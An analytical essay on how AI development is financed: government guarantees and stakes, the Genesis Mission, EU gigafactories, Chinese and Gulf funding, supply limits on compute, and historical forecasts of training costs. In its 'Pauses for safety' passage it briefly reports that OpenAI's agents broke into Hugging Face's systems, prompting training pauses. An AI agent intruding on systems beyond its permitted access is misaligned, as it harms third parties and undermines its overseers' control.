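A loan guarantee can be valuable even if the government never pays out. Suppose a company borrows $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data center and lenders want 10 percent interest a year. With a guarantee, they might accept 5 percent, which would save the company $1.9 billion a year. If the company has a 20 percent chance of defaulting on the whole loan and the lenders could recover half of it, the government's expected loss is $3.8 billion. Taxpayers would bear much of the risk that AI revenue falls short.

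Friar quickly withdrew the word "backstop", writing that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments", according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout on November 6, saying that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. The next day, officials told reporters that they were not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

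However, OpenAI had asked for other help. In a letter to the White House on October 27, Lehane (2025) proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and offering grants, loans and guarantees to manufacturers of inputs such as copper and transformers. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published on November 18. She wrote that OpenAI wanted guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centers, and that it might be trying to become so entangled with the economy that the government would not let it fail. She also asked OpenAI when it would seek or accept government support.

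Lehane's letter proposes the guarantees for manufacturers, and Warren's description of them goes further. But the tax credit could have been worth more to OpenAI and its partners than most guarantees. It refunds 35 percent of qualifying investment, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI's Stargate program planned more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If all of that qualified, the credit would be worth more than $140 billion.

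### What the United States has paid for

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. Trump created it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI and supercomputers, and the Department of Energy leads it. Published totals for its funding range from a few hundred million dollars to billions, depending on how firmly the money is committed.

| Genesis Mission money | Amount |
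|---|---|
| Commitments by federal agencies | more than $5 billion |
| Contributions by companies, including compute and access to models | $2.5 billion |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion |
| Ceiling in the Senate's draft budget | about $468 million |
| Larger "phase II" project awards announced in October 2026 | $159 million |

Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said in November 2026 that it was "limited by funding". Much of the $5 billion was still to come when agencies announced it. For example, the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led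 Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of the money may also have come from other research, though Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

The Genesis Mission awards go to many small projects. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $159 million in awards, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. OpenAI has also pledged $200 million to the mission and Anthropic $150 million, mostly as access to their models.

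The government has been more willing to buy shares. It holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint counts 43 deals totaling around $30 billion. The count includes no frontier laboratory, although *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covered one proposal in July. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Asked later about investing in both companies, Trump said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

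Such a stake would fund new models only if the government paid for new shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion, but OpenAI would receive no money if it gave the shares away. It might gain protection instead, as Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the laboratories may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

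### Europe's gigafactories

In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan for AI gigafactories, which are partly state-funded data centers. Germany's research ministry describes them as having more than 100,000 AI chips each, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). In July 2026, the European Union opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories and put the total investment at more than €30 billion.

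Most of the €30 billion planned for the EU's AI gigafactories is money the EU hopes to attract. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that up to €10 billion would be public and at least €20 billion private. Stan's (2026) *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* reports that only about €1 billion was committed at the launch. The EU has promised €5 billion of its own, but €4 billion of this depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that politicians have yet to settle. Eighteen of the 27 member states have pledged about €3 billion between them, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government declined, saying its budget had no room.

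Construction of the AI factories had not begun by November 2026. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* says potential bidders doubt the business model, because few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. Public money is supposed to cover 34 percent of the cost of the chips and nothing else. If chips made up half the lifetime cost of a site, public money would pay for 17 percent of the total. Private investors have to supply the rest and will want paying customers, so the plan leaves European compute largely dependent on revenue.

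### China and the Gulf

China's government pays for a larger share of its country's AI investment than the American government does. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital expenditure on AI would reach up to $98 billion that year, with about $56 billion from government and $24 billion from the large internet companies. The four largest American spenders on data centers invested about $410 billion that year, more than four times the estimated Chinese total.

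China's best-known vehicles for state funding are investment funds. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). A national AI fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). The chip fund is an investor in the AI fund, so adding the two totals counts some money twice. Registered capital is money that shareholders have promised to pay in over several years, and the funds may take longer still to invest it.

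Local governments in China subsidize compute more directly. Some cities issue vouchers that cover part of a company's bill for renting it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. These subsidies lower the cost of each experiment, but they can't supply the advanced chips that export controls keep out. Public money also reaches developers themselves, as when a state-backed fund took part in DeepSeek's fundraising in June 2026.

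The Gulf states invest mainly in American laboratories. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and was one of the four founding investors in Stargate. Gulf governments want income for when oil earns less, as well as access to chips and models, so they may accept a lower return than a private fund would. Their largest announcements are hard to connect to actual spending. In March 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but the figure covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI.

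### Comparison with Manhattan and Apollo

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* converts peak annual spending on two earlier national projects into today's money by taking the same share of current GDP. The table also includes the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026, which the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results.

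| Spending in one year | Share of American GDP | Amount today |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four companies in 2026 | about 2.4% | $725 billion |
| Senate draft for the Genesis Mission | about 0.0015% | $0.47 billion |

The NASA figure includes its other programs. Apollo alone took roughly half of it, so some comparisons put both projects at 0.4 percent. The companies' figure includes ordinary cloud services, warehouses and buildings abroad. Even if only half of it went to AI in the United States, the four companies would be spending about three times as much, as a share of GDP, as the Manhattan Project did in its peak year. At the full figure, they would spend the Senate's $468 million in about six hours.

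Epoch AI calculated that $244 billion a year for three years could pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is nearly 6,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 240 times that used for Grok 4, which was still the largest known run in mid-2026. Such a run would put the country about two years ahead of the existing trend. The three-year total of $732 billion is almost exactly what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

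The companies have not carried out such a run because they compete with one another and use many of their chips to serve customers. A government could pay or order them to pool their chips for one run that none of them could afford alone. This would require little new hardware, but customers would lose service and the companies would lose revenue that pays for later models.

A government could also fund a laboratory through a slump. The $113 billion or more that OpenAI would need from investors between 2028 and 2030 averages about $38 billion a year, or 0.12 percent of GDP. But if OpenAI's costs and revenue both grew 3.5-fold a year, the gap between them would grow just as fast, from $38 billion in the first year to $133 billion in the second and $466 billion in the third. A government that spent the share of GDP that NASA received at its peak could cover the first two years but only about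 half of the third. Public money on that scale would therefore only postpone the limit by a few years, unless revenue caught up with costs by then.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI might match human researchers by about 2027 and then automate AI research, producing systems that would give whoever controlled them a decisive military advantage. In his view, a start-up could not protect such systems from Chinese spies and should not control them alone. He therefore expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, working with the laboratories and cloud companies, while Congress approved trillions of dollars for chips and power.

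He also extended existing trends to forecast private spending, putting worldwide AI investment at roughly $500 billion in 2026 and suggesting it could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027. He thought a single training cluster might cost more than $1 trillion by 2030. His 2026 investment forecast was, if anything, too low, since four American companies alone planned $725 billion of capital expenditure. He was less accurate about the timing of revenue. He suggested that a large technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

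The 2030 cluster looks more expensive than he supposed. He expected it to use about 100 gigawatts, which would cost $3.8 trillion at today's price of about $38 billion per gigawatt, or 12 percent of current US GDP. Companies may build a smaller cluster, or the cost per unit of computing may fall enough that they don't need one that large.

The date he gave for a national project has not yet arrived, but governments have provided little of the money he expected. Private investment has exceeded his forecast without public funding, so by the end of 2026 security and control were stronger reasons for a national project than a lack of money.

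### Budgets, procurement and politics

Congress turned down $1.2 billion for AI and quantum research in a year when four companies planned to spend 600 times as much. Legislators must weigh AI against pensions, health care and defense, and they know private investors are already paying for it. If a government waits until those investors withdraw, its tax revenue may be falling too.

State programs also move slowly compared with AI development. Lehane (2026) warned Congress that models improve within months, while the government needs much longer to deploy new compute. If the EU chooses its gigafactories in early 2027 and they open 18 months later, about three and a half years will have passed since von der Leyen's announcement. If the cost of a frontier training run grew 3.5-fold a year over that period, a budget that covered one run at the time of the announcement would cover about an eightieth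 of one when the gigafactories opened.

Political opposition could block support even when money is available. The Trump administration took its corporate stakes without approval from Congress, and CBS News quotes a Cato analyst who expects Democrats to investigate the stakes after winning control in the midterm elections. Sacks's argument against a bailout also gives politicians a reason to let a single laboratory fail, since a country with several frontier developers can lose one and keep its lead.

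A crisis could change these attitudes quickly. In 2008 Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the financial system about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, though few legislators would have considered voting for it several months earlier. That sum is close to the four companies' planned spending for 2026. A military threat or the sudden failure of several laboratories might lead to a similar vote for AI. Within weeks, the money could rescue existing companies and pay for chips already in place, but new data centers would take a year or two to build.

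## Whether money, chips or electricity sets the pace

Money from customers, investors or governments speeds up AI development only if it can buy more compute. When chipmakers have sold all their output and utilities have no grid connections to offer, a larger budget mainly raises prices. The financial argument therefore holds only if money is the binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input would change little.

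### What another billion dollars would buy

The compute that a laboratory can add in a year is roughly

min(*M* ÷ *p*, *C*, *E* ÷ *e*),

where *M* is its budget, *p* the price of a unit of compute, *C* the number of units suppliers can deliver, *E* the available electric power and *e* the power each unit needs. The smallest term is the binding constraint. Suppose a laboratory can afford 5 gigawatts of new capacity, its suppliers can deliver chips for 4, and its sites have power for 3. It adds 3 gigawatts, and a larger budget helps only if it can buy more power.

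A practical test of what limits the pace is how much compute another billion dollars would buy this year. If chips, memory or power are sold out, the money mostly raises their prices. If suppliers have unsold capacity, the money buys compute immediately, so developers are short of money or customers.

The answer can differ between one laboratory and the whole industry, because a laboratory can outbid someone else for chips that already exist. For the industry, it depends on how far supply responds to price. If suppliers provide *ε* percent more compute for each 1 percent rise in price, buyers who spend *s* percent more get about

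*s* × *ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*)

percent more compute. With *ε* at zero, a 10 percent increase in spending brings no extra compute. With *ε* at 1 it brings 5 percent, and with *ε* at 4 it brings 8 percent. Supply responds little within a few months and much more over several years, as new factories and power plants open.

### Shortages up to October 2026

Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", Tom's Hardware reports. But it could get more compute by paying more, as it did with short-term contracts in the third quarter.

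Rental prices suggest that the shortage was general. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but the H100's rental price rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17 to 21 percent on October 1. Three weeks later, a Nebius executive predicted that the company would sell all its 2027 capacity, according to 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다*. Nebius has an interest in saying so, but it could hardly have raised prices that much if its chips had been idle.

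In one case from China in early September, a customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a three-month rental, about 18 percent above a recent transaction price of 85,000 yuan, and found none available. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* concludes that availability had replaced price as the main obstacle to deals.

Memory was also in short supply. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers have expanded its production partly by taking capacity from ordinary memory. Alderson reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one ordinary memory product rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects relief only when new factories open in 2028. This price is indirect evidence about AI chips, which use a different kind of memory. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to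 spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

Electricity takes longer to arrange. In early 2025, data centers in Northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years for power, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* attributes the problem to the difficulty of connecting new sites, not to a lack of energy.

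### Unsold servers in November

On November 30, 2026, The Information reported that suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear unsold servers. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* gives the details. An executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent in recent weeks. Another company's chief executive had signed leases at up to 20 percent below the October average. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. Some AI companies were trying to find others to take over capacity they had already agreed to rent.

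By the billion-dollar test, money or demand had become the scarce input in this part of the market, but the size of the change is uncertain. One unnamed executive reported the largest fall, while an index of on-demand rents for Nvidia's B200 chip fell only 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24. SemiAnalysis saw a similar fall and then a small recovery.

Part of the cause was weaker growth in customer spending. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) had estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold, though Epoch warned that its measures of demand were poor. By November, customers were using more AI, but token prices had fallen sharply as OpenAI and Anthropic competed with each other and with cheap open models. An economist at the payments company Ramp told Axios that the businesses that used AI most were slowing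 their spending fastest, as quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026).

American policy also added to supply. New rules made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced chips in Asian data centers, so the owners of those data centers offered the capacity to American customers. Added supply can lower rents even if demand for AI doesn't fall. One index of rents for Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

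Chips remained scarce in China. A B300 rack that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million there in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. That autumn, an extra billion dollars would have bought far more compute for an American laboratory than for a Chinese one.

### How to read rental prices

If the rent for an aging chip rises, that is good evidence that demand has outgrown supply. It doesn't show which input is scarce, because the rent covers the chip, its memory, the building and the power together. A fall in rent is even harder to interpret, since it can come from more supply or less demand.

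Published rental prices for chips also differ. Silicon Data's figures show the B200's price rising from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, an increase of up to about a fifth. Another tracker, Ornn, reported a rise of 120 percent by October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The extra two months may explain some of the difference. Prices also depend on the provider, type of service and contract, as S&P Global Energy noted when it launched its own daily assessments.

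Even an accurate index covers only a small part of the market, because most capacity is under long private contracts. It also does not show whether a laboratory could rent enough chips for a frontier training run. Cloud companies often let customers reserve hundreds or low thousands of chips for a few weeks or months, while the largest runs need tens of thousands or more in one connected cluster.

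Forecasts based on these prices have a poor record. In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported that the software company Cast AI expected prices to fall sharply soon. Rental prices for the H100 and B200 fell by about 23 percent in the first quarter of 2026 but then rose well above their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

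High chip rents also make physical and financial limits hard to separate. In November 2025 a B300 chip rented for $4.55 an hour, so $1 billion would have rented about 25,000 for a year. At the October 2026 price, it would have rented about 14,800. A shortage of chips has reduced what a laboratory's money can buy, so the laboratory appears to be short of money.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to 2030

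In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each of four possible limits, the researchers estimated the future supply and the share one developer could obtain, then calculated the largest training run this would allow, assuming runs last two to nine months.

| Limit | Largest run possible in 2030 (operations) | Change by late 2026 |
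|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | looser than expected |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | supply roughly on course |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | probably looser, but disputed |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | still distant |

Latency sets a minimum time for each training step, because signals must pass through a model's layers in order no matter how many chips share the work. Taking the four limits together, the researchers concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible. They expected power to be the first limit reached and chips the second. They did not try to settle whether anyone would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. If training compute grew about threefold a year from Grok 4, the largest publicly known run, it would reach that size by 2030.

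Power has grown faster than the study assumed. It expected American data centers to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. The world already had about that much by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, though comparing an American figure with a global one is loose. The study also expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. The largest site had about 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026, and the capacity of the largest site has been doubling every ten months, which would take it to 5 gigawatts in 2028. In April 2025 Epoch AI still expected power to be a more serious limit than chips or capital by 2030, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports, but by December it was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought.

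A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s, according to the study's calculations. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a laboratory with a fifth of it will have nearly 20 million by early 2028, though it will need some of them to serve customers.

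However, training compute has been growing fivefold a year, twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Developers can close the gap by training for longer or by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but neither can continue for long. Without longer runs, a laboratory that raised its share from 10 to 40 percent could sustain that growth for only two more years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so they can still increase their share for a while by outbidding other users.

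Data was the most uncertain limit. The study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, roughly 30 times the largest known training set, and that text would run short in about five years. Developers have since moved much of their training to reinforcement learning, which depends less on collected text. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that this may not solve the problem, because reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities that a model has already learned from text. Latency hasn't limited training yet, since the largest known run is about 6,000 times smaller than the low end of the estimated latency limit.

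### Longer waits for larger projects

The 2024 study calculated what would be possible by 2030 but focused less on how investors would make decisions along the way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, argues that investors will increase spending in steps, waiting to see the returns on each one, and that larger steps take longer to build.

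| Investment in compute | What has to happen | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 6 months |
| about $3 billion | build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| about $30 billion | upgrade a chip factory | about 2 years |
| about $300 billion | build a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

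Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. On the existing trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035. In this account, physical and financial limits reinforce each other, because slow construction delays the evidence that investors want before they pay for more.

The predicted slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI had estimated the growth of OpenAI's compute at 2.2-fold a year, but it now finds the company's compute spending growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. This is a weak test of the forecast because most of that spending is on projects much smaller than a trillion dollars. Waits can also be shorter than the table suggests. For example, xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

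### Paying to get past a physical limit

xAI reached that speed partly by renting gas generators for its Memphis site instead of waiting for the grid. Expensive electricity can be worth buying because the chips cost so much more. The cost of building a gas plant has risen from about $1,000 to over $3,000 per kilowatt in a decade, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*. For a one-gigawatt plant, that is an increase of about $2 billion, or roughly 5 percent of the $38 billion that a one-gigawatt data center costs. A developer that avoids a year's delay can easily recover that sum.

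Money can't remove every limit so quickly. Gas turbines have a backlog of several years, so a developer that pays for early delivery may only delay another buyer's. A new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build at almost any price, and until it opens, extra spending on chips mainly determines who gets them.

Because supply responds late, the binding constraint can change from one year to the next. The laboratory in the example, which has power for 3 gigawatts, might rent generators to raise that to 4.5, and chips would then be the limit at 4. A year later, new factories might supply chips for 7 gigawatts just as investors cut the budget to 3.5, and money would become the limit. The 2026 market moved in a similar direction. The total computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, and by November customers were slowing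 their spending and share prices had fallen.

In August 2026, before that fall, an Epoch AI study of Anthropic concluded that financing was "unlikely to be the immediate blocker" to growth in frontier compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This still seems right for Anthropic, which raised about $117 billion in November. It is less convincing for companies like CoreWeave, which depend on borrowing to build data centers and now face much higher borrowing costs.

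### Pauses for safety

Laboratories also slow down for reasons unrelated to money or supply. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face the month before. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after further incidents involving its agents. More money would probably not have shortened either pause, so a slower pace is not by itself evidence of a funding limit.

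## How much a spending slowdown would delay progress

Since 2018, researchers have tried to calculate when frontier training would become too expensive to keep growing. Some of the dates they gave have now passed. Their calculations rest on the same relation:

years until the ceiling = log(most anyone would pay ÷ present cost) ÷ log(annual growth in cost).

The growth rate of costs usually matters more than the spending ceiling. If costs grow tenfold a year, a funder with ten times as much money can continue for only one more year.

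### Carey's forecast of 2018

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Computing became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that the largest experiment at the time, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million.

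Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development. If a company would put at most that much into one experiment, private money could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years, until sometime in 2022. The American government could extend it to 2023 or 2024 by spending 1 percent of GDP, which was then about $200 billion. Even hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years.

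Carey was right that the trend had to end, and it ended before anyone reached these limits, as he warned it might. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train, a five-hundredth of his private limit. Cottier and colleagues found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while Carey's figures imply five- to eightfold. Part of the difference comes from the data, because later studies covering more models found that compute doubled only about every six months.

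### Cotra's forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford enough compute to train an AI that would transform the world economy. One input was the most anyone would pay for a single training run. She expected this to reach $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

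Cotra based the figure for 2040 on the finances of large technology companies. Several held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and their market values were about ten times as large. She thought such a company could borrow 10 to 50 percent of its value for a promising enough project, and so spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The final training run might account for between a tenth and a half of that spending. For the longer term, she capped spending on a run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

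Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million, the most of any known run by the end of 2025. Cotra's central forecast was about twice that, though her conservative one was $300 million. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she had become less confident that there would be a billion-dollar run. Her forecast included unreleased models, so it could still prove right if a more expensive run was kept secret.

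Experienced forecasters did worse despite having more recent information. In a 2022 tournament, "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, gave a median forecast of $35 million for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024. GPT-4 passed that figure less than five months after the tournament closed, and GPT-4.5 cost about eleven times as much. Some participants argued that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for years. One team cited Carey's essay as evidence that rapid growth couldn't last.

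Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress by more than she misjudged spending. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's later estimates and finds her spending forecast close. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later estimate is 3 times. She had taken a rate from a study of image recognition and lowered it because she thought researchers would improve more slowly on a goal they couldn't measure directly.

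As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that gap on a log scale. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, its median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

### Lohn and Musser's forecast of 2022

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extrapolated the same OpenAI trend as Carey, in which compute doubles every 3.4 months. At cloud prices, the largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027.

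They also calculated that, by the end of 2025, a single run on the trend would occupy every AI chip in every data center for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have broken. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, when the trend implied 20,000. (A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for one day.)

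Lohn and Musser predicted that the trend in training compute would break, and that growth would probably slow rather than stop. Compute grew fivefold a year after 2020, compared with more than elevenfold on the old trend, even though the most expensive known run as of June 2026 had cost about one sixty-thousandth of American GDP. Their estimate for GPT-4 was also fairly good. They expected it to need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. Later estimates put its compute at about half that and its cost at $40 million, or roughly twice as much at rental prices.

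Their institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing too. Its *Summary of Scaling AI* cites diminishing returns and the cost of training and running the models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue has since surged, which suggests that weak demand did not hold growth back for long.

Slower growth in training costs has delayed the ceiling on spending but not removed it. If the ceiling is 1% of American GDP, it is now about $305 billion. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million in July 2025, the cost of the largest training run would reach that amount in late 2032 if it grew 2.4-fold a year, or in late 2030 if it grew 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* uses the same threshold, following Cotra, but puts it at $233 billion based on 2021 GDP. Spending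 could slow much earlier if investors or customers lost interest.

### A simple calculation of the delay

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. If a funding shortage slows compute growth to 1.4-fold a year, slightly less than better chips would provide on a flat budget, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year.

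Growth compounds, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithms of these factors:

log 4.2 ÷ log 12 = 0.58.

Progress continues at 58 percent of its former pace. A milestone that was two years away needs 144 (12²) times the present effective compute. Reaching it at the slower pace takes about three and a half years (2 ÷ 0.58).

The delay would be shorter if the slowdown began later. Laboratories order compute a year or two ahead, so existing orders might keep compute growing fourfold for the first year. Reaching the milestone would then take about 2.7 years.

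A laboratory could also protect its final training runs by cutting experiments. If the final run takes 10 percent of research compute, a laboratory with no additional compute could raise that share to 40 percent and make its next run four times as large. This would leave a third less compute for experiments, which could make later models worse.

### When better algorithms need more compute

The simple calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year whatever happens to compute. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to find and test new methods. If good ideas become harder to find, researchers will need more experiments each year to keep improving algorithms at the same rate. Slower growth in compute would then slow algorithmic progress too.

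The table applies three assumptions to the same example. "Half" means that half of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends on growth in compute, and the rest comes from things the slowdown doesn't affect, such as researchers' skill.

| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on growing compute | Annual gain in algorithms | Annual growth in effective compute | Time to reach the two-year milestone |
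|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.5 years |
| half | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.9 years |
| all | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 8.2 years |

In the last row, algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does. The growth rate of compute falls to 24 percent of its former value (log 1.4 ÷ log 4), so algorithms improve by a factor of 3 to the power of 0.24, or about 1.3, a year. The milestone arrives more than six years late instead of one and a half. The delay caused by a given spending cut therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can improve algorithms without more experiments.

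### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of such a delay. It forecasts models' 50 percent time horizon, a measure developed by the research organization METR. This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

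Their model has three steps.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *C* is training compute.
2. Algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*, where *E* is the compute used for experiments. A larger *β* means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a larger *λ* means that additional experiments help more.
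3. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at *λ* ÷ *β* times the same rate.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute. They conclude that the growth rates of time horizons and compute are proportional, since both were steady from 2019 to 2025. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore also halve the growth rate of time horizons. This is the "all" case in the table above.

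They then used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability | 2 years |
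| One-month tasks at 50 percent reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80 percent reliability | 7 years |

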